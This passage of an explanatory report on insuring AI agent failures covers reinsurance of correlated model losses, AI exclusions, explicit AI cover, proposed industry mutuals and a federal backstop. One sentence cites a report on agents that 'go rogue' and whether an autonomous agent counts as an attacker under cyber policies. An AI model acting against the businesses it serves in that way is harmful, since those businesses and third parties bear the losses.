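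A reinsurer sells insurance to insurers and pools. To remove the gap left by a $10 million fund, it would have to cover up to $20 million above that amount, and it would pay out $200,000 a year on average. Locking up another $20 million in collateral would cost the pool $1 million a year. Reinsurance would therefore save the pool money at any annual premium below $1 million, which is five times the average payout.

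A reinsurer can usually hold less capital for this risk than the pool can, because it also covers risks such as storms and shipwrecks, which don't always cause losses in the same year as a model failure. That advantage disappears if the reinsurer covers many pools that use the same model. If it had promised $20 million to each of 100 such pools, one bad update to that model could cost it $2 billion.

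Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products, endorsements and types of exclusion, and found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many insured firms. They suggest that reinsurers could either cover a model failure up to an explicit limit, much as they cover a named storm, or exclude it and sell separate cover. They expect limits and exclusions to appear before a large reinsurance pool does. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, also face an obstacle because nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger for an AI disaster.

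### What insurers offer in late 2026

Many businesses already have insurance that might cover an agent's mistake, because older policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in this "silent" cover, which insurers have not priced. A business may learn whether its policy pays only after it makes a claim. If a pool relies on its members having other insurance, several of those policies could turn out to exclude the same event.

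Insurers are now removing much of this uncertainty by excluding AI. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available for American general liability policies in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. One proposed exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, covers any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation that AI was involved could be enough to exclude a claim. AIG, however, obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to use it.

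The changes have continued into the autumn. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability insurance and that most clients of insurance brokers haven't checked their policies. Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording, confirmed in July that it was considering exclusions specifically for AI agents. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) found that insurers were reviewing whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker under existing cyber policies.

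There is also a small market for cover that names AI explicitly. CSIS lists limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla and up to $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re instead sells a guarantee that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Leung and colleagues explain that Munich Re limits each guarantee and requires regular reports, which could help it notice many similar failures early.

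The largest of these limits exceeds the $30 million shock in the running example, but the policies cover individual firms. An insurer might not accept 1,000 operators under one policy, or might not cover a failure of the model they share.

Insurers' main fear is still an upstream mistake that hits many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by CSIS, spoke of "1,000 or 10,000 losses". That fear is largely untested. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, described claims so far as very limited. Doyle opposed broad exclusions but wanted to better understand how AI risks accumulate. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits if cover remains available.

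### A proposal for industry mutuals

Afroze proposes separate mutuals for finance, healthcare and human resources. Vendors and users of AI systems would have to join once they reached a certain size, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year. Contributions would depend on the amount of use and safety practices. Victims could claim directly from the mutual without proving fault, and the mutual could then recover money from members who had broken its rules.

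Compulsory membership prevents adverse selection, because careful firms can't stay out. Afroze answers the objection about moral hazard by arguing that members share every loss and so have reason to demand safety from one another. But that incentive is weak in a large pool, where each member bears only a tiny part of its own losses. The inspections, suspensions and recovery of money that Afroze also recommends would probably do more to reduce moral hazard.

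Under the proposal, each mutual would pay the first $50 million of a claim, and all the mutuals would share the part from $50 million to $500 million. They would jointly buy reinsurance for losses above that. Sharing helps if a healthcare failure doesn't affect the finance mutual, but not if both industries use the same faulty model. Suppose one update costs each of three mutuals $200 million. Each pays the first $50 million itself and passes the other $150 million to the shared layer, which then totals $450 million. Each mutual's third of that is $150 million, so it pays the same amount it would have paid alone.

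Industry mutuals would therefore need limits on shared models as well as on individual claims. They would also need new laws to make membership compulsory and to let competitors agree on prices and safety standards without breaking antitrust rules.

### A layered federal backstop

CSIS proposes that the US government pay for catastrophic AI losses only after private money runs out. Insurers and AI companies would cover a first layer of losses, and the industry would be called on to fund a second. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but introduce it in stages, because nobody yet has enough data on losses to set the amounts. It recommends building a national database of AI incidents first.

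The law would have to define which model failures qualify, how large the combined losses must be, and who decides. Losses need to be combined across insurers because a $30 million loss at one pool would be far too small to need federal help. If the threshold were $500 million, it would take 17 such losses to reach it.

One objection to such a guarantee is that it would subsidise risky behaviour. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, which helped bring private cover back. But Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear model, in which the industry pays first, and report that it has earned the government a modest net revenue. They also argue that the government would probably have to help after a disaster anyway. By agreeing in advance,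 it can require safety measures and charge premiums in return.

Some scholars doubt that a special scheme is needed. CSIS reports that the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability were exaggerated or unwarranted. They said existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a specialised market to develop as it had for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they were right, a backstop would cost nothing because it would never have to pay.

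That reply is incomplete because a guarantee can change behaviour before anyone uses it. If the state promised free cover above the first $10 million in the running example, taxpayers would take on an average cost of $200 per agent per year. Operators would also have less reason to avoid the most popular model, because the state would pay for most of a shared failure. A premium could reduce this problem if it covered at least the expected cost and were higher for firms that rely on widely used models.

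Leung and colleagues rank a government backstop last among the arrangements they expect to develop, partly because no shared AI failure has yet forced politicians to act. Until a law creates a backstop, a pool should promise only what it can pay without state money.
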